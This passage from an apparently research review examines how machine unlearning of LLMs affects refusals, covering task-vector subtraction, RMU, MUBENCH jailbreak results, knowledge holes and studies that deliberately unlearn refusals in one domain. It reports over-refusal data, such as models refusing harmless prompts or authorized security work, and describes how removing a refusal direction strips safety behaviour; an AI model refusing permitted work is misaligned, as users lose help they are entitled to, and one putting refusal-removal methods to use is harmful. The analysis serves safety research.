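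SKU (selective knowledge negation unlearning), from *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), changes how the copy is trained by combining three objectives. The copy learns to give harmful answers to harmful prompts, as in plain subtraction. It also learns to answer those prompts with harmful answers taken from other prompts, which should make the vector represent harmful answers in general and not just particular pairs of prompts and answers. Finally, training pushes the copy's predictions on normal prompts away from the original model's. SKU then subtracts the whole difference between the copy's weights and the original's, with a scale of 1.

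On Llama 2 7B, plain subtraction reduced harmful replies from 57% to 35%, and SKU reduced them to 3%. Most of SKU's advantage over plain subtraction came from the mismatched answers, since removing them raised the rate to 28.5%. Removing the third objective raised the rate only to 5.5%, but it also raised perplexity on normal prompts from 24.9 to 30.5.

It is less clear why the third objective should help. Liu and colleagues reason that if the copy moves away from the original on normal prompts, subtraction will reverse the move. But subtraction starts from the original model, and close to that model a step in either direction changes the predictions by roughly the same amount. Subtraction could therefore take the model just as far from its normal behaviour in the opposite direction. Its replies to normal prompts did change a great deal. An automatic score of their similarity to the original's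 replies fell from 0.85 for the original itself to −1.21 with SKU and −1.29 without the third objective. Neither Ethos nor SKU includes an objective for keeping refusals.

### Which skills survive in robots

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what subtracting a task vector removes besides the targeted skill. They studied models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their main model could perform ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they subtracted the task vector of a separately trained expert from the main model, then tested all ten skills again.

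At a scale of 1, for five of the ten skills, the robot mostly lost the target skill and kept a fair share of the others. Three skills were hard to remove. For the remaining two, the robot lost all its skills.

The researchers then chose a suitable scale for each of the five successful cases and tested the models from new starting positions. The robot failed every attempt at all five target skills. On the other skills, it kept an average of 52% of its original success rate, ranging from 78% for the edit with the smallest scale (0.75) to 4% for the edit with the largest (1.25). Four of the five edits reduced the success rate on at least one supposedly unrelated skill to zero.

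The angle between the task vectors did not explain which skills survived. The average cosine between the ten vectors was only 0.011, but on another set of tasks with similar cosines, the remaining skills fell to an average success rate of 5.8%. This does not fit the two-dimensional picture, in which a cosine near zero means that removing one skill leaves the other intact. The average cosine can be low even when some pairs of vectors are more alike. Cosine also treats all weights as equally important, although a model may be far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

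For one target skill, Wang and colleagues also compared subtraction with methods that train on the forget set. Plain gradient ascent reduced the success rate on all nine other skills to zero. Subtraction left their average at 74%, down from 93% before the edit. Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained skills left it at 88%, so even a simple retain term can be worth the extra data and computation.

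Subtraction also seems to hide a skill more than delete it. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited robot performed the removed skill in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned it still failed every time.

Robot control is a demanding test because a small error changes what the robot sees next, and errors can build up over an attempt. A refusal may depend on only a few opening words, so we can't infer much from these percentages about how many refusals a chatbot would lose. But the experiment shows that complete suppression of a target and small cosines are poor evidence that an edit has left everything else intact.

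### Oversized and repeated subtraction

For a small enough change, a model's loss on any other material, such as refusals or ordinary text, follows the approximation

$$L(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \alpha\tau) \approx L(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\tau\cdot\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\tau^\top H\,\tau$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the loss bends. The linear picture keeps only the term with α. Doubling the scale doubles that term but quadruples the next one, so even if the linear term is zero, a large enough subtraction can do serious damage. Still larger steps make the whole approximation unreliable. Zeng and colleagues' guarantee has the same restriction, because it assumes that the loss stays smooth within a neighbourhood of the fine-tuned weights.

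The fine-tuned copy writes fluently because every training step rewarded it for predicting real text. Subtracting the task vector moves the weights to the opposite side of the original model from that copy. The model was never trained at those weights, so training does little to keep its output fluent there.

In Gao and colleagues' tests on OPT-1.3B, perplexity under plain subtraction rose sharply once the scale exceeded 0.5. In the main robot experiment, suppressing the three resistant skills required a scale of at least 1.25, and at 1.5 the robot could no longer perform any of the ten skills. The range of scales that suppresses the target without destroying other abilities may therefore be narrow or may not exist.

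Repeated subtraction can reach the same region in small steps. If each forget vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the safety vector and the same length, one subtraction at full scale removes only 10% of the safety vector, but ten remove all of it. The total distance also grows. Ten orthogonal vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 3.2, or 6.1 if every pair has a cosine of 0.3.

*Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports the effects of removing copyrighted text from Llama 3.1 in ten successive rounds of unlearning. With task-vector subtraction, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 66% after the first round to 49% after the fifth and zero after the tenth. Random guessing would give about 25%, so zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. General ability declined only gradually under NPO.

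Later rounds may also require larger changes than earlier ones. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that forgetting one set of data makes a model partly forget related sets that have not yet been removed. It proves that, under its assumptions, this leads to larger weight changes when a related set is removed later. The Lima example suggests why, because the same four training steps raised Lima's logit much more when the model knew the fact less well. A fact that an earlier round has made less likely therefore gives a longer task vector, and subtracting it at the usual scale moves the model further than before. In the paper's experiments, successive removals reduced general ability more than removals that each started from the original model, for the same amount of forgetting, and the gap widened with each round.

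Keeping the total change small does not always prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed several robot skills at once, they reduced the scale so that the combined change stayed about as long as a single task vector. With two skills removed, success on the control skills fell to 10%, and with three or more the robot could do nothing. Making the vectors orthogonal to each other or to the retained skills did not solve the problem. At full scale the robot still collapsed, and at half scale it kept some ability in the skills it was supposed to lose.

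## Side effects when harmful or private content is forgotten

Few studies have run several update rules on the same safety-trained model and then counted its refusals. The most direct comparison is MUBENCH, a benchmark Zhao and colleagues built to test unlearning as extra safety training. The model with the most safety training refused many more requests, including harmless ones, after unlearning harmful answers.

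### Seven methods on LLaMA-2-Chat

Zhao and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Two use gradient ascent, one with mismatched answers added. Three subtract a task vector (the plain version, Ethos and SKU), and the other two are NPO and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal states. The forget set had 1,400 examples from 14 categories of harm, and the retain set was TruthfulQA. The researchers tested each model on 18 datasets. Four contain harmful prompts, two (XSTest and OKTest) test for false refusals, and twelve measure general ability. Human annotators judged the replies to XSTest and OKTest, and only full refusals counted as false refusals.

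The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-Chat. HarmfulQA is a set of 1,960 harmful prompts not used in the unlearning, and the jailbreak column averages results across ten attack methods.

| | Forget-set prompts refused | HarmfulQA prompts refused | Successful jailbreaks | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4% | 67.2% | 53.3% | 8.0% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.5% | 95.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 2.65 |
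| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 92.1% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 99.7% | 3.55 |
| NPO | 94.9% | 92.8% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 88.9% | 92.2% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 99.4% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 57.2% | 4.27 |
| SKU | 67.2% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 8.9% | 5.25 |
| RMU | 67.2% | 67.7% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 5.06 |

All five methods that made the model refuse harmful prompts more often also made it refuse harmless ones much more often. The original model refused HarmfulQA prompts 59 percentage points more often than safe XSTest prompts. This gap shrank to 46 points after task-vector subtraction and 38 after NPO. After gradient ascent, the model refused the safe prompts slightly more often than the harmful ones. False refusals were less common on OKTest but rose from 5% to 56% with gradient ascent and to 25% with Ethos.

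In one XSTest prompt, the user asks where to find a murder of crows, meaning a flock. The original model gave birdwatching tips. After gradient ascent, it refused to help anyone find or harm a living being. It also refused to correct the grammar in an MT-Bench paragraph about a lost purse, on the grounds that the paragraph contained harmful language.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall in successful jailbreaks as a sign that unlearning erases harmful knowledge. But a model that refuses nearly every XSTest prompt will also refuse most jailbreak prompts, whether or not it retains that knowledge. NPO raised refusals of plain harmful prompts about as much as gradient ascent did, but 39% of jailbreaks still worked on the NPO model. One attack, which shows the model examples of harmful answers, succeeded 12% of the time against the NPO model, compared with 4% against the original.

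The update rules in the table were applied at different strengths. Gradient ascent and NPO both ran with a KL penalty on TruthfulQA, and the researchers stopped training before the output broke down. NPO went through the forget set about once, while gradient ascent used at most 400 examples but a learning rate 20 times higher. Without the penalty and early stopping, gradient ascent would probably have produced broken text instead of many of these refusals.

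The retain set also affected the scores. Ethos, which trains directly on TruthfulQA, raised the model's score on that test from 37.8 to 61.4. But the model's average on the general benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 44.5, a decline that a developer who checked only TruthfulQA would have missed.

### The refusal-region explanation

Unlearning can make a model refuse more even when the forget set contains no refusals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety training creates a region of internal states from which the model refuses, and that unlearning moves the states produced by other prompts into this region.

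Their evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and can reduce thousands of coordinates to two for plotting. For each prompt, they took the internal state at the last token in the model's top layer. In the original LLaMA-2-Chat, the harmful prompts that the model refused formed a group distinct from the ones it answered. Gradient ascent moved the points for both harmful prompts and harmless XSTest prompts towards the refused group. RMU moved neither set. In Mistral and Vicuna, the refused and answered prompts were close together even before unlearning. The researchers take this to mean that these models had no distinct refusal region.

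The plots are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the model computes the first token of its reply from the same state that the researchers plotted. A model that is about to write "I cannot" must be in a state that makes those words likely, so the shift partly reflects the model's new tendency to refuse. The shift doesn't explain why training on harmful answers moved the prompts in that direction.

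The results for the other two models only partly fit the explanation. AdvBench, in the first column, is a set of 520 harmful instructions.

| | AdvBench prompts refused | Successful jailbreaks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 8.7% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 11.4% | 81.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral, NPO | 98.9% | 75.7% | 11.6% |
| Mistral, Ethos | 88.5% | 53.4% | 3.6% |
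| Vicuna, original | 21.5% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Vicuna, gradient ascent | 32.1% | 80.2% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna, NPO | 76.2% | 85.7% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna, Ethos | 89.6% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Gradient ascent made both models only slightly safer, as the explanation predicts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes a model significantly safer only if the model has had preference training. This is mostly true for jailbreaks, but NPO made Mistral refuse nearly all AdvBench prompts, a larger gain than on LLaMA-2-Chat and with far fewer false refusals. If Mistral had no distinct refusal region, something else must have produced these refusals.

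With Ethos, both LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna responded "I have no comment" to a request for help with terrorism. They may have learned the phrase from the TruthfulQA data in the retain set, where it is an accepted answer to many questions.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that preference training matters. Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn harmful answers in two versions of Zephyr-7B that share a base model. The jailbreak success rate fell from 74% to 61% in the version with preference training, but rose from 77% to 85% in the version with only supervised training. The comparison covers only one unlearning method and only jailbreaks.

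### Representation misdirection

RMU works on the model's internal states, not directly on the probability of an answer. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's internal state at a chosen layer when it reads text $x$, and let $u$ be a random direction that stays fixed during training. RMU minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$$

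The first term pushes the state on forget-set text towards $u$, scaled to a length set by $c$. The second, the retain term, keeps the state on retain-set text close to the reference model's.

Once this training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same input for all forget-set text, so the next token depends very little on what the text said. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model becomes less confident in its tokens and writes wrong or nonsensical answers. The same mechanism hinders attackers who use gradients to search for a jailbreak suffix, because changing a token in the prompt barely changes the internal state and the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. Barez and colleagues cite work that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to this injected noise, which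 appears when the model detects harmful context, rather than to removal of the knowledge.

Dang and colleagues found that RMU is less effective in middle and late layers because the forget loss fails to converge when the model's normal states are longer than the target length $c$. Their variant adapts the target length to the length of the states.

A failure of this kind probably explains why RMU changed almost nothing in MUBENCH. The refusal rate on the forget set went from 67.4% to 67.2%, and the model still listed steps for infiltrating a government agency in nearly the same words as before. If RMU had worked, that answer should have become garbled. The results are therefore little evidence that RMU does little damage to safety training. RMU can suppress harmful answers. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, the rate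 of unsafe replies to forget-set questions asked as plain prompts fell from 20% to 0%, while false refusals on XSTest rose from 4.0% to 11.6%.

The choice of direction can matter much more than this. *Beyond Forgetting*, whose refusal experiment came up earlier, modifies RMU to use directions that correspond to a concept. It finds a direction for refusal by training a simple classifier to tell the model's internal states on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones. During unlearning, it either adds this direction to the states on forget-set text or removes it from them. The forget set came from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and the retain set from Wikipedia. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a random direction as the control. A lower WMDP score means more forgetting.

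| Change during unlearning | Harmless instructions refused | Harmful instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.8% | 98.1% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Random direction added | 4.8% | – | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Refusal direction added | 100.0% | – | 31.8% | 62.5% |
| Random direction removed | – | 98.1% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | – | 1.9% | 38.4% | 55.1% |

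Adding a random direction and adding the refusal direction led to almost the same scores on WMDP and MMLU. But the model trained with the random direction behaved much as before, while the one trained with the refusal direction refused every harmless instruction in the test. The refusal score counts replies that contain certain phrases, such as "As an AI language model", so it may miscount some, but not enough to explain a difference this large. The effects were smaller on Zephyr-7B, where refusals of harmless instructions rose from 9% to 38% and refusals of harmful ones fell from 90% to 49%.

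The same technique changed how truthful a model was. Zephyr-7B chose the true answer to 39.0% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions before unlearning. Adding a truthfulness direction raised the score to 44.9%, and removing it lowered the score to 26.1%. Random directions changed the score by less than one percentage point.

Random directions rarely affect refusals because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are close to orthogonal to any given one. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has less than a 3 in a billion chance of having a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 with the refusal direction. But random directions can do other damage. After one run with a random direction, Mistral-7B failed to label 93% of positive sentences as either positive or negative.

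Some developers choose a refusal direction on purpose. *Unlearners Can Lie* proposes a method called ReVa, which *Beyond Forgetting* describes as RMU with a refusal vector as its target. It is meant to make an unlearned model say that it cannot answer instead of writing nonsense. ReVa's experiments use only WMDP. Given the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a developer using such a method should also count how often the model refuses ordinary instructions.

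### The ripple effect

Unlearning can also have side effects that developers want. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that when a model forgets some harmful answers, it becomes less likely to give others that were not in the forget set, which they call the ripple effect. For example, a model that forgets how to steal may also stop explaining how to make a bomb.

The experiment used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, half of them for training. Each training request came with a refusal and a harmful answer, the latter from a model without safeguards. The retain set consisted of 1,000 ordinary dialogues. Besides RMU and DPO, the experiment included two methods that are new here. Circuit Breaker makes the model's internal states on harmful answers orthogonal to the original ones. Safe Unlearning combines NPO with training on refusals and on the retain set. The table gives the share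 of unsafe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the other 100 requests, along with false refusals on XSTest.

| | Plain requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | Prefilling attacks | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set training only | 25% | 67.8% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 17% | 54.3% | 88% | 4.4% |
| DPO, larger β | 0% | 24.1% | 12% | 8.8% |
| DPO, smaller β | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
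| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 29.6% |

Teaching refusals alone helped little, while methods that strongly suppressed the harmful answers blocked nearly all the attacks in the table. RMU and Circuit Breaker include no refusals in their losses, so the effect doesn't depend on teaching the model to refuse. However, garbled replies count as successful defences in these figures. The baseline may also be unusually weak, because training on harmless dialogues can erode a model's safety training.

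Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers. They plotted the original model's internal states and found that harmful answers formed a cluster separate from harmless ones. Jailbreak prompts moved the states for harmful questions into new clusters. This helps explain why refusal training fails against these prompts, since it depends on recognizing the question.

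Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. The forget set included an answer that recommended a fake ID for buying a gun. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would recommend a fake ID in answer to a question about airport security, which was not in the training data, fell from 0.15 to less than one in a million. The model also became very unlikely to begin an answer to a harmful request with a phrase like "Here are some ways". For a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928.

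The researchers' results suggest that much of the harmful knowledge survives Safe Unlearning, although they describe the process as forgetting it. They wrote 100 harmless questions about related facts, such as how cash machines work or what legal uses a VPN has. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. The models seem to have mainly lost the ability to start or continue a harmful answer. This has the same effect as forgetting when someone sends a plain request for bomb instructions, but it may not when someone asks a series of innocent questions and puts the answers together.

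The effect is weaker for requests that can be met in many different ways. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts still got unsafe replies from the Mistral model to 26% of the unseen requests after Safe Unlearning and to 52% after RMU. Many of the failures were open-ended requests, such as one for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated. Such an article can be written without the phrases and steps the model has forgotten. Other failures involved subtle discrimination or requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as how to build a chemical sprayer.

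*SoSBench* found much less spread when it used RMU to remove hazardous scientific knowledge from Zephyr and Mixtral. The share of harmful answers fell slightly, mainly because the models did worse in biology, and the benefit did not transfer. This may be because answers to harmful requests share a form, such as a cooperative opening followed by numbered steps, that scientific material mostly lacks.

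### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* looks for knowledge holes, which are valid questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answers are not in the forget set. To find holes close to the forgotten material, the researchers first took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if the forget set explains how to mix ingredients for a bomb, a test question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

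They used three methods to make Mistral-7B-Instruct forget 50 harmful answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances, with TruthfulQA as the retain set. For RMU, they tested an existing version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. Another language model graded the replies. The first column gives the share that received the lowest grade, which usually means the text was incomplete or gibberish. The original models gave no such replies to these questions.

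| | Lowest grade on questions near the forget set | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 6.70, 5.49 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 38.5% | 6.70, 5.08 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| NPO with retain term | 31.7% | 6.70, 6.04 | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 7.26, 6.96 | 58.5%, 57.4% |

MMLU scores barely reflect the damage. MT-Bench scores reflect it better, but the mismatch version scores lowest even though gradient ascent with a KL penalty makes the model fail nearly twice as many nearby questions. RMU's results are not directly comparable with the others because they come from a different model and forget set.

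The researchers then trained a language model to write questions that would make each unlearned model fail. Between 82% and 99% of the questions they kept received the lowest grade. Because the search selected for failures, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The results do show that the models also fail outside the immediate topic and that an automated search can find hundreds of failures.

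The holes were hard to repair. After gradient ascent with mismatched answers, the researchers trained the model on the failed questions. This restored good answers to the nearby questions, but harmful replies to the forget-set prompts rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training, and to 90% with training that pulled the model's predictions back towards the original's. The researchers also added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but in each of three rounds the search found new questions, and the model's answers to 87% to 95% of them received the lowest grade.

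In MUBENCH, Zhao and colleagues used the same Mistral model and retain set as the knowledge-holes study, but gradient ascent hardly affected the model's writing, and its MT-Bench score rose slightly. The two studies used different forget sets and different stopping rules. Zhao and colleagues stopped before replies became meaningless, and the model still refused only 38% of the forget-set prompts. The knowledge-holes study trained until harmful replies disappeared, by which time the model answered many harmless questions with gibberish. For a model with only a weak tendency to refuse, gradient ascent may have no stopping point that avoids both too few refusals and gibberish.

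### Is this one kind of generalization?

False refusals, the ripple effect and knowledge holes all arise when training on the forget set changes replies to other prompts. Researchers call the change generalization when the other prompt is harmful and damage when it is harmless. The approximation from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* applies to both cases in the same way, because it depends only on how similar the prediction errors and internal states are.

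That explanation is incomplete, because more protection against unseen harmful requests does not always mean worse responses to harmless ones, though in some results it does. For Llama-3.1, a smaller β in DPO reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 24% to 0.2% but quadrupled false refusals. In MUBENCH, every method that made LLaMA-2-Chat refuse more harmful prompts also made it refuse many more harmless ones.

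Circuit Breaker blocked nearly as many attacks as the smaller β setting did, with only 5% false refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested Safe Unlearning for three kinds of spread in the same Llama model. The model gave almost no unsafe answers to unseen harmful requests and refused 30% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it still answered 97% of harmless questions about related facts. The damage seems to have depended much more on alarming wording than on subject matter.

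In the knowledge-holes study, by contrast, answers to between a third and three quarters of harmless questions near the forget set got the worst grade. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 varied dialogues as their retain set, while the knowledge-holes study mostly used TruthfulQA. Their method, Safe Unlearning, also taught the model to refuse the harmful requests. The test questions were also written differently in the two studies.

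I think the three effects probably come from the same process but need not occur in fixed proportions. The retain set can limit which prompts the update affects. The model's replies to those prompts depend on the alternatives available, which are often refusals in LLaMA-2-Chat and gibberish in a Mistral model after too much unlearning.

### Private and copyrighted text

Nearly all measurements of refusals so far come from models made to forget harmful answers or hazardous knowledge. A short literature search found no study that compares how often a safety-trained chatbot refuses dangerous requests before and after it forgets private or copyrighted text. Such a study may exist, but the comparison is not part of the standard evaluation.

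Recent work still relies on TOFU and MUSE, which contain no harmful requests. *EvoMU* (2026), for example, tests its unlearning method on both.

*Decouple to Forget* (2026) comes closer because it uses a jailbreak prompt. It makes models forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, then asks about the authors inside a role-play prompt. After gradient ascent and NPO, the models still did not reveal the forgotten answers, but their text became far less fluent. Under NPO, perplexity was at least $10^7$ on questions about forgotten authors and at least $10^8$ on questions about the others. DPO was more stable but reduced the quality of answers about retained authors. The experiment measures leaks and fluency, but not how often models refuse dangerous requests, because its questions are about invented writers.

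Unlearning private or copyrighted text may damage refusals less than unlearning harmful answers, because a biography shares few phrases with instructions for making a weapon and probably puts the model in quite different internal states. Yuan and colleagues' results on TOFU suggest that the main risk is that the model starts answering "I don't know" to harmless questions that resemble the forgotten ones.

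Unlearning can damage refusals even when the forget set has little to do with dangerous requests. In *Beyond Forgetting*, the forget set was technical text without any refusals, yet removing one direction from the model's states on that text nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful instructions. The researchers chose that direction deliberately, and an ordinary privacy request would be unlikely to hit it by chance. But gradient ascent changes many weights at once and doesn't slow down, and repeated task-vector subtractions add up, so either could accidentally affect refusals.

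The missing measurement would be easy to make, because several of the TOFU studies already use Llama 2 chat models, which have had safety training. A researcher could test those models on a set of harmful prompts and the safe prompts from XSTest before and after unlearning. The first test would have to come after the model has been fine-tuned on the invented authors, because that fine-tuning may itself weaken refusals, and the researcher could otherwise attribute the damage to unlearning.

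## When refusals themselves are forgotten

In most unlearning studies, the forget set holds harmful answers, private facts or technical text, and any damage to refusals is a side effect. Some developers instead want to remove refusals on one topic, and they need to know whether the model still declines dangerous requests on other topics. In the most direct test, two small chat models lost many refusals outside the chosen topic, while their general test scores barely changed.

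### Why developers want fewer refusals on one topic

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) argue that one fixed set of refusals cannot suit every use. For example, a general chatbot may be right to avoid detailed medical advice, but a medical chatbot must give it to be useful. Retraining a model for each use would cost too much, so they look for a way to adjust a model that has already been trained.

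Security work raises the same problem, because defenders have to study attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for protecting systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that said the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Rewording those prompts to leave out the authorization lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%.

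In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that many cyber defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, trained partly to refuse fewer security requests and available only to approved users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it completes 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for Sol. Removing the separate filters around Sol raises its figure only to 2.0%, so nearly all of these refusals come from the model itself. The announcement does not name the training method or give refusal rates for other subjects.

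Refusals on one topic probably cannot be cleanly separated from the rest. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only attack-related words and statements of authorization did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore seem to refuse prompts based on their overall resemblance to harmful content. Dangerous requests on different topics may share that resemblance, so an update that weakens refusals on one topic could also weaken them on another.

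### Two models and seven kinds of refusal

Mushtaq and colleagues tested this on chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used each model's own refusals in one domain as the forget set and trained the model with NPO, at first without a retain term. One forget set covered cybersecurity, with 620 refusals from Mistral and 700 from Qwen. The other came from 637 prompts about physical safety (the paper's "safety" domain), such as whether to put a fork in a wall socket.

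The comparison method was ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers generated by models without safety training. NPO has the practical advantage of not requiring such answers.

They then tested seven domains: the two targets, toxicity, bias, sensitive content such as nudity and gore, medical and legal matters, and privacy. A language model judged the replies and counted a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal. For toxicity and bias, the judge instead decided whether the reply was toxic or biased. A typical bias prompt describes two people of different religions and asks which of them committed a crime, although the text gives no way to tell. A model passes if it answers that this is unclear.

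The table shows the refusal scores before and after NPO. For toxicity and bias, the score is the share of replies without toxic or biased content.

| | Mistral, original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Physical-safety refusals unlearned | Qwen, original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Physical-safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
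| Physical safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| MMLU | 59.1% | 59.4% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

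Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a fairly narrow effect. Mistral lost 30 percentage points in physical safety but no more than about 6 in any other domain. Qwen lost 7 points in physical safety and 10 in sensitive content.

Unlearning physical-safety refusals did much more damage. Mistral's bias score fell by 57 points, and it lost about two thirds of its refusals on medical, legal and privacy questions. Its cybersecurity refusals fell to 10%, almost as low as when the researchers targeted them directly. Both models ended with a lower score on cybersecurity than on physical safety, the domain the researchers had targeted.

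The loss of refusals barely showed in MMLU scores. Mushtaq and colleagues used MMLU to decide when to stop training, choosing a version of the model whose score on five subjects had dropped by less than 3%. This rule preserved general knowledge but not refusals. Qwen's first-token probabilities on prompts from the other domains drifted further from the original model's as training continued, so a stopping rule that included those prompts could have detected the change.

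The models also became less likely to refuse XSTest prompts. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 51.5% to 10.5% after it unlearned physical-safety refusals, and Mistral's fell from 42% to 34.5%. Mistral's starting rate is far above the one Röttger and colleagues found for an earlier version. The scoring probably counts more than plain refusals of safe prompts, so the change in each rate is more informative than its level.

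The two forget sets may have had different effects because one was more varied. The cybersecurity prompts came from two attack categories in one benchmark, while the physical-safety prompts came from several benchmarks and probably resembled more of the test prompts. The training method also differed for Qwen, where the researchers changed all the weights to remove physical-safety refusals but trained only small added matrices to remove cybersecurity refusals. Changing all the weights may have widened the damage in Qwen, but it cannot explain the same pattern in Mistral, where both runs used added matrices.

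Qwen needed the stronger training because at first it kept refusing in a different form. The original model answered the question about the fork and the wall socket with a warning never to do it. After NPO on the added matrices, it produced the source code of a web page with the error "403 Forbidden". Some of the probability that NPO took from the original refusals had moved to refusals written as computer code.

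### Ordinary fine-tuning spreads too

Fine-tuning on harmful answers caused a similar loss of refusals in other domains. The table compares the two methods in percentage points, using averages calculated from Mushtaq and colleagues' scores.

| | Loss in target domain, NPO | Loss in target domain, fine-tuning | Average loss in the other six, NPO | Average loss in the other six, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
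| Mistral, cybersecurity | 61.0 | 59.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 83.0 | 80.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, physical safety | 57.5 | 68.2 | 28.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, physical safety | 79.7 | 84.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |

The domain made a much larger difference than the method. For physical safety, the effects of NPO spread slightly more than those of fine-tuning in Mistral and less in Qwen. NPO preserved general knowledge better. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.7% to 65.5%, while NPO lowered it by 0.2 points.

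A simplified model shows why the method may matter so little. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and training changes only the last layer, which turns an internal state $h$ into two logits. Let $g(h)$ be the refusal logit minus the compliance logit. Training on one prompt, with state $h_1$, adds a multiple of $h_1$ to the weights behind one logit and subtracts the same amount from the weights behind the other. If this lowers $g(h_1)$ by $d$, and a second prompt has state $h_2$, then

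$$\Delta g(h_2) = -c\,d$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two states and both have length 1. In the table, training has lowered the probability of refusing the first prompt from 95% to 5%, which makes $d$ about 5.9. The second prompt is not in the training data.

| Cosine between the states | Second prompt refused, originally 95% | Second prompt refused, originally 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
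| 0.2 | 85% | 32% |
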